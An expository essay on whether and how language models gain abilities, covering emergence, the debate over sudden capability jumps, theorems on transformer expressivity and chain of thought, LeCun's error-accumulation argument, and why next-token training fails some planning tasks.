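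The simplest example in Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. It flips inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends equal time in each orientation. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips a tenth as often. A sugar molecule made by a living thing, with about 40 atoms, never flips at normal temperatures, so a chemist has to treat its left- or right-handedness as a lasting property. The fundamental laws are the same in all three cases. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, even though they already had every fundamental law they needed.

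Anderson argues against inferring a large system's behaviour from its parts, and his argument applies equally to people who expect a great deal from large systems. He also acknowledges that the analogy he draws between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture may not be useful.

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more exact definition of what he called weak emergence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, describes it as an "innocent" form of emergence, already common in the sciences of complexity. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if we can derive it from the starting state and the rules only by simulation. A well-known candidate in the Game of Life is the R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern that takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Conway, who at first followed patterns by hand, found no quick way to see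 how this one would end.

Some philosophers object that the definition concerns what we can derive, not what the system is like. It also doesn't help much in judging abilities, because we usually find out what a transformer will output by running it, so its blunders are probably as weakly emergent as its successes. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, instead calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. What is unexpected depends on the observer, so a phenomenon could stop being emergent once people got used to it.

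For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a simpler, higher-level description that still predicts what the system does, so that we can ignore most of the detail below. They reject surprise as a criterion, and they don't require an abrupt change. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without the position of any molecule.

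The adder has such a description too, since anyone who knows that it adds can predict its output without tracing 50 gates. Krakauer and colleagues note that engineers rarely call such systems emergent, because somebody designed them to behave that way. For a trained network, they want evidence from inside it, such as a compact internal model that the network actually uses. They think good test scores can't provide that evidence. They find some suggestive cases in language models but consider the evidence incomplete.

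This is a sensible standard for "intelligence", but a system can have a capability without meeting it. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word for doing more with less, by adapting a few compact ideas to many problems. They use the calculator as an example of something capable but not intelligent, and they expect many abilities of language models to exceed ours as a calculator's do. A critic who accepts their whole argument can therefore still agree that a model can do arithmetic or write a program.

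### The dispute over sudden jumps

In research on language models, "emergent" came to mean something narrower. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues repeat a typical example from a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

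Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they argued an all-or-nothing score can jump suddenly while the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly, though they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

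Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |

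The left-hand column rises in nearly equal steps. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model could hardly do the task until quite late, and then suddenly learned it.

We can do a similar calculation for the addition scores. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of single digits right. Each doubling of the model's size adds about 19 points to the digit score between the two smaller models and about 13 between the two larger ones, while the gain on whole answers rises from about 6 points to about 19. The jump disappears when we measure digit scores per doubling, partly because the last two models were far apart in size. Real digits aren't independent, since a missed carry affects the next column, so this shows only that steady progress could have produced those scores.

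The mirage argument is about how suddenly an ability appears, not whether it is real. The largest model got 80 per cent of the sums completely right. For someone who needs correct sums, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

Smoother scores didn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave two multiple-choice exams to models saved at different points in training. Besides accuracy, they measured two smoother scores, the probability assigned to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with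 higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. With the same data and settings, some seeds give a sudden improvement as models grow and others a steady one. The proposed explanation is that a model tends either to learn a skill or to miss it, while the probability of learning it rises continuously with size. Suppose this probability is 10 per cent for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 90 per cent for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends on chance. Training many large models is too expensive, so this evidence comes from toy models and from larger ones that the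 researchers partly reset and retrained.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measurements, including word length and vocabulary, change together, and interprets these changes as signs of a real reorganisation during training. However, the models are small, and a change in vocabulary is not the same as a new ability to do a task.

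*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives more direct evidence by tracing sudden gains to attention heads that learn to pick out a few relevant tokens. Altering a small set of heads in pretrained models could bring out abilities before they arose naturally, so in those cases the models must already have had most of what the abilities required. The loss can fall smoothly despite these sudden gains because it averages over many skills that are learned at different times, and each one lowers it only slightly.

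A half adder also gives wrong answers until its last wire is connected. Similarly, Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program that works only when complete will improve abruptly when somebody adds the final piece, and they do not consider this emergent.

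## What can a network made of these operations compute?

The proof that AND and OR gates can't produce XOR works because it identifies a property of the gates that rules the task out. The objection that a network "only multiplies and adds" doesn't identify such a property. Mathematicians have proved comparable limits on neural networks, and also some results showing what networks can compute. Each result applies to a particular architecture with a specified number of layers, numerical precision or number of written tokens.

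Nearly all of these theorems are about representation, meaning whether any weights exist that would make the network do the task. Whether training would find those weights and whether a given model has them are separate questions. Enthusiasts sometimes cite a proof about representation as if it showed what today's models do, and critics sometimes treat one model's failure as proof that no weights would work.

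### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer of nonlinear units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, provided it has enough units. This result is called the universal approximation theorem. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units, whose output is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Adding several of these units with different weights gives a line that bends wherever we want, and a line with enough bends can closely follow any continuous curve.

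When the inputs are only 0s and 1s, we can build the network by hand. Suppose it should output 1 for the string 101. One unit calculates

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$$

which is 1 for 101 and 0 for the other seven strings of three bits. We add one such unit for every string that should get a 1, and the sum of their outputs is then right for every possible input.

This network is a lookup table, much like Blockhead. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) notes that the naive construction grows exponentially with the length of the input. Half of all strings have an odd number of 1s, so a table that detects them needs 524,288 units for strings of 20 bits and more than $10^{29}$ for strings of 100.

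The theorem also doesn't cover training. If the training examples include only half the strings, some networks fit every example and get all the remaining strings wrong. So universal approximation refutes the claim that no network could compute a given function, but it isn't a reason to expect a particular network to compute it.

### Parity

The theorems are more informative about networks that must handle inputs of many lengths with the same weights, as language models do. Their standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A simple way to solve it is to read from left to right and switch the answer at every 1. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, points out that the same task arises in logic, where the effect of repeated "not"s depends on whether their number is odd or even.

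Hahn began with a simplified transformer with hard attention, where each head takes its value from the single position with the highest score. He proved that we can fix a small share of the input symbols in a way that draws the heads' attention to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Since parity depends on every symbol, the model must get some long strings wrong.

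Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average. Flipping one bit changes the plain average of 10 bits by 0.1, but the average of 1,000 bits by only 0.001. Hahn showed that with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, the effect of one symbol on the final result also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for an input of length $n$. The model's probabilities after strings with an odd number of 1s and strings with an even number therefore move closer together as the strings get longer, and its loss approaches that of guessing.

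A model can still be right by a tiny margin. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at any length. The first layer averages the bits, which gives the number of 1s, $k$, as a fraction of the length. Each position carries a mark that alternates between −1 and 1, and the second layer uses these marks to test whether position $k$ is odd or even. For example, the string 10110 has three 1s, and position 3 has the mark for odd numbers.

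Their construction gives each position an encoding that depends on the length of the whole input, which a model reading from left to right doesn't know in advance. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed this and other impractical features, but needed four layers. They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. The proof uses the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average is $n$. For a one-layer transformer, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$.

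Transformers can therefore represent parity, but Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues report in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) that practical transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin explain in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that weights that fit such a function lie in very steep minima of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, so training has trouble settling there. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on the same contrast between what we can construct and what a transformer readily learns.

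### The limits of a single pass

Another task is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first and third". With only two cups, this would be parity, since the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. Counting isn't enough for five cups, because the order of the swaps matters.

We can carry out the swaps one at a time or share the work. One group of helpers combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, a second group combines the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. No known method of feasible size keeps the number of rounds fixed as the list of swaps grows.

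A transformer that answers immediately has that restriction. It processes all the tokens in parallel within a layer and runs the layers one after another. The number of layers is the same for every input, so a longer list only adds work within each layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, then the transformer, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class called $\mathrm{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, where each gate tests whether enough of its inputs are 1 and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in a class called $\mathrm{NC}^1$, so it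 is outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if the two classes differ. Under similar assumptions, such a transformer also cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly.

Most experts believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that it's still open whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input length. The survey also stresses how much depends on modelling choices. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer falls into a weaker class and can't even determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s.

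The theorem also applies only to inputs above some length, which may be very long. If each round of the cup method took five layers, a model with 100 layers would have 20 rounds, in principle enough for a million swaps. When a large model loses track after 50 swaps, it is probably because training didn't produce the right weights, rather than because of the limit on representation.

These results don't support dismissing neural networks because their operations are simple. Hahn points out that a recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, can compute parity at any length. It also uses multiplication, addition and a nonlinearity. The difference in what the two designs can compute comes from how these operations are arranged. Engineers chose the transformer's arrangement because parallel work makes training on huge amounts of text practical.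 Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Suppose the cups start as ABCDE and the model writes the new order after each instruction. After "swap the first and third" it writes CBADE, and after "swap the second and fifth" it writes CEADB. The model needs only the previous line and one instruction to write each line, however long the list of instructions is.

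The written text serves as extra memory by storing results that the model would otherwise have to recompute. It also lets the model perform more steps in sequence. Within one pass, information moves only up through the layers, but a written token goes back in at the bottom, so the next pass can build on it. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has run 50,000 layers in sequence. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and others showed that by writing tokens, a model with a constant number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

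In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of written tokens. Together with results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, this gives the following picture for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | What suitable weights can achieve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
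| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as tracking five cups |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

To prove the results in the last two rows, mathematicians make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which has a current state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step: the symbol written, the new state and the direction of the move. To read the current cell, the network adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's position. It then uses attention to retrieve the symbol written when the head was last there. For example, if the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, it is at cell 1. It was last there at the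 second step, so the cell contains the symbol recorded in the second token.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly more general form of the transformer's rescaling of numbers between layers. Later work has removed some of the idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and others that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine if they can write unlimited tokens.

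*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of $r(n)$ tokens that is at least $n$, and any positive $\varepsilon$, a transformer can solve problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens that it can't solve with $r(n)$. For example, some problems can be solved with about $n^{1.1}$ tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $n$. Known translations between transformers and Turing machines had implied only that $r(n)^9$ tokens can do more than $r(n)$. The paper improves on this by padding the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of written tokens small relative to the input's length. Unlike the argument about the cups, the proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

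A polynomial number of tokens can still be far too many to use. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $n^3$ is a billion, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum. The table also assumes that the model has learned to write the right tokens. For parity, at least, writing out the steps helps with learning too, since Bavandpour and colleagues report that it makes the steep minima much less steep.

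### Next-token predictors as universal learners

The theorems so far concern the architecture, but Malach (2023) proved one about the training objective in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, states informally that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset that will train even a linear next-token predictor to approximate that function.

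A linear predictor only weights the earlier tokens and adds them up, so it can't learn XOR from inputs and answers alone. It can learn to compute XOR if the training text includes intermediate steps. In the half adder, four NAND gates compute the XOR of two digits, and a single weighted sum with a threshold can compute each NAND. If the text lists the output of every gate in order, each output is a NAND of two earlier tokens, so the predictor can learn to produce them one at a time until it reaches the XOR.

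The theorem implies that, for any efficient computation, some text would teach a next-token predictor to carry it out. This is a strong reply to the claim that a system trained only on next-token prediction can never do more than superficial pattern matching. However, the theorem doesn't establish that such text exists on the internet, and somebody who already knew the method would have to write the list of gate outputs.

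The word "efficiently" also matters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone can easily produce such documents by choosing two primes first and multiplying them. A model that has to continue the document from left to right must factor the number, and mathematicians believe no efficient method exists for large numbers of this kind. The order of generation does impose a limit here, though a person given only the first half of the document would face the same difficulty.

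### A universal computer in a prompt

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) tests an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of constructing ideal weights. The paper translates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system, a simple machine that rewrites a string. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first two symbols of the string, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. The resulting system has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols.

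They put all the rules into one prompt, removed randomness from the model's output, and confirmed that the model answered correctly for each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols that has a rule. They didn't need to test long computations separately, because the model receives only the prompt and one pair of symbols at each step. If it handles every pair correctly, it will handle any sequence of them correctly.

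The idealisation is that the string can grow without limit. The model can't hold such a string, so another program must store it, show the model two symbols at a time and add the output to the far end. In normal use, by contrast, a new token goes directly after the text the model has just read. Schuurmans and colleagues regard their procedure as a natural extension of ordinary generation, but one could also say that the model supplies the rules and another program supplies the memory. The model must also keep giving the same output for the same input indefinitely. The procedure is extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the right takes 980,400 steps, each of which requires running the model.

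Even very simple systems can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that under the same procedure, a table that predicts from at most three preceding symbols can simulate any Turing machine. Such a table extends Karpathy's table of letter pairs only slightly, and Rule 110 is universal despite being simpler still. The experiment's specific finding about Gemini is that it can follow 2,027 rules from a prompt without a mistake. It doesn't show that Gemini could find the rules for a new problem, which would be a capability in the ordinary sense. Universality neither guarantees that capability nor rules it out.

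Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call this conjecture extreme and haven't been able to prove or refute it.

### LeCun's argument about errors

A long chain of thought is useful only if the model can keep it correct. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks from 2023 that models which generate one token at a time can't do this. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable is

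$$P=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ for 100 tokens and $0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$ for 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on $e$. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Even if we accept both assumptions, the formula shows that longer answers require a lower error rate, not that they are impossible. For an even chance of success over 100,000 tokens, the model could make only about seven errors per million tokens.

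The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. In the Gemini experiment, if the model handled a pair of symbols correctly once, it would do so every time, so the probability of success wouldn't fall with length. A single wrong rule would cause the same error whenever it came up. In ordinary text, errors can cluster in difficult passages. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 100 answers of 100 tokens each, an error rate of 1 per cent. If they all fall in 10 of the answers, 90 per cent of the answers are free of errors, rather than the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent.

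The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Let $r$ be the probability, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. In the long run, the share of the time it spends on track is

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$ this is about 91 per cent, and it stays there however long the text becomes. A model recovers in this way when it writes "that can't be right" and then corrects the line. Such recovery works for a proof or a program, where only the finished result counts, but not for an action the model can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

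Cao and Vempala address accumulated error with a theorem about recurrent networks. If training minimises the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size, no test of limited size can reliably distinguish $k$ tokens generated by the model from $k$ tokens of real documents after the same opening text. The required network size doesn't depend on the length of the document. Training on a loss measured one token at a time can therefore still produce coherent passages. But the opening text always comes from a real document, so the theorem doesn't cover LeCun's case, in which a model continues from its own earlier mistake. It also assumes that training finds the minimum.

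Results from recent long tasks suggest that errors aren't always permanent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, whose solutions to mathematics problems became much longer and more often correct during reinforcement learning. Some solutions went back to re-examine an earlier step. Training may also have lowered the error rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recovery, but it does show that longer answers aren't necessarily worse. Claude's repair of Piper's video game was also a recovery, helped by a crash that made the error visible. The bugs in her critic's software project remained until a person found them.

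## What does training on a simple objective make a network learn?

Theorems about what a transformer could compute leave open which weights training will actually give it.

### What the next token can depend on

To predict the next word well, a network has to do something other than look up past cases. The obvious way to use past cases is to count which words usually follow the last one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did this by hand in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied down the word after it. His text sounds like English for a few words at a time. Counting longer sequences soon fails because many sensible short phrases have never occurred anywhere, as Williamson (2026) points out in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. When Williamson wrote, Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna".

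Sometimes the network has to do much more. Unlike "2 + 2 =", a sum such as "48,317 + 26,945 =" is unlikely to be in the training text, since there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. A network that can carry digits will still predict the answer. Williamson's own example is a page from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol hidden in the middle of a proof. The wording shows that the symbol stands for a point, but not which point. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is.

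Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same argument using the example of a detective novel. On the last page the inspector announces who committed the murder, and the next token is the murderer's name. Word statistics can narrow the choice to the characters in the book, but a predictor that does much better than guessing among them on new novels must be using the clues.

Williamson concludes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Leaving understanding aside, the argument works for abilities, because a system that reliably names the murderer in new novels has the ability to do so. But the argument assumes that the system already predicts the murderers' names well, and a model can have a low average loss even if it predicts them poorly.

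### How much one name is worth

Suppose a model gives the murderer's name a probability of 0.1, roughly a guess among ten characters. It then learns to solve the case and gives the name 0.9. The loss on that token falls by

$$\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

Training minimises the average loss per token. If a murder mystery has 100,000 tokens, solving the murder lowers that average by about 0.00002. If the same novel has 6,000 commas and the model raises the probability of each from 0.50 to 0.51, the loss falls by about 0.02 per comma. This lowers the total loss over the novel by 119, which is 54 times as much as solving the murder does.

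A network tends to learn common patterns first. Williamson shows samples from a small transformer at three points in its training on Shakespeare. It produces nearly random letters after 200 steps, mostly real words and a speaker's name in capitals after 1,000, and lines that sound like Shakespeare but make little sense after 2,400.

The incentive is stronger than the figure of 0.00002 suggests, for two reasons. Many of the skills that help with the murderer's name also help elsewhere. Keeping track of who was in the library at nine o'clock improves predictions of dialogue throughout the book. The common patterns also run out. Researchers have found that the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, roughly follows

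$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+AN^{-\alpha}+BD^{-\beta}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and the other letters are constants. As models and datasets grow, the last two terms shrink. Once a model handles commas about as well as anyone could, more of the remaining savings must come from rarer and harder tokens. However, the formula predicts only the average, so it doesn't tell us which abilities a model will gain on the way down.

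Training on this objective can teach a model to solve murders, but doesn't guarantee it, because the model can also lower its loss on the murderer's name without solving anything. It can memorise the ending, which for a famous novel appears in many reviews and summaries, or learn that the least likely suspect usually did it.

### What the long-range theorem guarantees

The theorem by Cao and Vempala seems to guarantee more, since it covers whole passages. It applies to tests that take a document up to some point, plus the next $k$ tokens, and output yes or no. Such a test might check whether a derivation contains a mistake. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over every position in the documents.

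The proof turns any successful test into a better model. Suppose a test has advantage $a$, and its yes means that something is wrong. We can then lower the probability of every continuation that the test flags and rescale the rest. Cao and Vempala prove that this reduces the next-token loss by at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

per token, and that a slightly larger recurrent network can make the corrected predictions. So if the best slightly larger network doesn't reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists. Nobody has to know what the test would have been. Their procedure picks a network size at random from a suitable range, trains that network and a slightly larger one, and compares the losses. With a probability of at least 0.9, these two sizes are enough.

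Cao and Vempala give the example of training text made up of mathematical derivations that a small network could check. A model of moderate size that minimises the loss on this text will produce correct derivations up to $k$ tokens long, with a small error rate.

The guarantee is much weaker for the detective novel, because the advantage is an average over positions. Suppose a test checks only whether the inspector names the right person, which happens at one position in 100,000. If the model names the wrong person 90 per cent of the time, the test's advantage is only 0.000009. A model could therefore satisfy the theorem with a tolerance of 0.1, or even 0.001, and still make this mistake 90 per cent of the time. A tolerance below 0.000009 would rule that out, but the theorem's bound on the size of the network grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so going from 0.1 to 0.000009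 multiplies the bound by more than $10^{16}$.

Cao and Vempala acknowledge other limits. The network stays moderate in size, but its running time can grow exponentially with $k$ because it works through every possible continuation. They think this growth is unavoidable for some texts, such as lists of large numbers with their prime factors. They also leave open how much training text the procedure needs.

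### A path-finding task that training fails

Cao and Vempala's theorem assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task where it doesn't. Picture several roads that leave one town and never meet again. The network receives a shuffled list of road segments, the starting town and a goal at the end of one road. It has to write out the route. For example, the segments might be

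4→9, 9→1, 1→6, 4→2, 2→8, 8→5

with 4 as the start and 5 as the goal. The answer is 4, 2, 8, 5. Anyone who works backwards from 5 finds it at once, since only one segment leads into each town.

They trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 such maps, then tested them on new maps with the same number and length of roads. With two roads of five towns each, counting the start, the three networks got 48 to 50 per cent right. With five roads they got 19 or 20 per cent, and with ten roads 8 to 10 per cent. These scores are all about what a network would get by choosing a road at random.

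Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to teacher-forcing, the standard practice of giving the network the correct earlier tokens at every position during training. When the network has to predict the 8 in the example, it already has the 2, so it can look up the one segment that starts at 2. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every town except the first one after the start, where the network must choose between 9 and 2. To check that the networks had learned the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them down a random road. On every type of map except those with 20 roads, the networks followed it to the end in at least 95 per cent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

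With two roads, choosing correctly instead of guessing lowers the loss by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ on one token of a very short answer, so the incentive isn't tiny. But the choice depends on a chain of lookups, and a network that gets one link wrong does no better than chance, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. Normally the network would learn the individual lookups by predicting the later towns on the route, but it already predicts those using the cheat. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a network to predict only the first town, it also failed.

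The network makes the wrong first choice and then follows the resulting path with almost no mistakes. This differs from LeCun's argument, in which errors accumulate.

Two changes to the training data show that the architecture can handle the task. In one, the network learned to write the route backwards, from goal to start. In the other, called teacherless training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy symbols, so that the network had to work out the whole route from the map. GPT-2 Large, the biggest network they tried, achieved the following percentages of correct routes:

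| Map | Random choice | Standard training | Route written backwards | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 roads of 5 towns | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 roads of 5 towns | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 roads of 5 towns | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 roads of 5 towns | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 roads of 20 towns | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Teacherless training fails on the harder maps because, without the cheat, the network can't even fit its training examples.

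Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with fiction. An author plans the twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it. A network in training receives those scenes and only has to continue them, so it may never learn to plan a twist of its own. The researchers say that they haven't tested very large models and that it's unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

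Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the wider claim unfounded or at least extremely limited. He found that training still failed with a constant supply of new maps, which rules out a shortage of examples. But small changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One was to list the segments of each road in order while still mixing the roads together. Another was to randomly hide or replace some of the revealed towns, a common way of adding noise to training data. His explanation is that the network needs practice on parts of the chain, which these changes supply. He refutes the claim that next-token training can't teach the task, but he doesn't show that it teaches the task well, because his fixes work less well as the maps grow.

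A more general remedy is to change the objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several future tokens at once. With one extra token and 500,000 maps, accuracy on two roads of five towns rose from 50 to 100 per cent. On maps where the road forks at every town, which removes the cheat, next-token training began to work as they added data. Predicting more tokens was still better in most settings, so the cheat can't fully explain why next-token training does worse. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, next-token training reached 10 per cent and training on seven tokens reached 87. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

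Huang and colleagues' networks all wrote their answers one token at a time, however they were trained, so writing this way doesn't prevent a network from looking ahead. DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models already use multi-token prediction in training, which is another reason not to infer their limits from the standard objective. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several such objectives made networks worse at predicting the next token. The paper's own method is to train a network to predict its next internal state, and networks trained this way solved close to 100 per cent of the road maps.

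### Evolution and the predicting brain

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is an even simpler objective than next-token prediction, and it produced people who prove theorems. Hussain and colleagues joke that anyone who dismisses a model because of its objective should also dismiss humans as "just" producers of children.

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander compares the training of language models to human evolution and learning. The genome can't store a mother's face or the vocabulary of a language, so evolution produced brains that learn. Alexander likens AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by predicting sensory input. The objectives that shaped a brain, reproduction and prediction, don't describe what it does during a particular task. A monk can vow celibacy even though evolution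 optimised his brain for having children. A child may learn addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but someone doing a sum isn't trying to predict a teacher. Alexander expects the same of language models, and cites work on how Claude handles line breaks internally as an example.

The comparison with evolution refutes the premise that a simple objective can only produce a simple system. It doesn't show that next-token prediction has produced any particular ability. Tapeworms evolved under the same objective as humans, and they can't add. The abilities each species evolved depended on what helped it reproduce, just as a language model's abilities depend on what helps it predict its training text.

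Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than text from the internet, and that competition for resources may have favoured more useful intermediate goals. Our ancestors also had bodies. A child can drop a cup and see what happens, whereas a network in pretraining gets descriptions of dropped cups, and its outputs don't change the text that follows. On the other hand, training text already contains proofs, plans and arguments, while evolution started with none. Hussain and colleagues add that people wrote this text with goals in mind, so a network that models those goals should predict it better.

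The comparison with the brain is less secure than the one with evolution. Alexander says that neuroscientists increasingly regard predictive coding as a key principle of the brain, and that it matches next-token prediction very closely but not exactly. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain works this way. One well-known objection, the dark-room problem, is that a creature that sought only to predict its senses would sit in a dark, silent room where nothing could surprise it. Defenders reply that evolution has given us built-in expectations, such as being fed. This is reasonable, but it means that inherited needs shape our learning along with prediction. If predictive coding is wrong, the argument from evolution still stands.

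### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning changes the incentive. If a program gives an answer 1 point for naming the right murderer in a novel and 0 otherwise, a model that improves from 10 to 90 per cent correct raises its average score from 0.1 to 0.9, however long the novel is.

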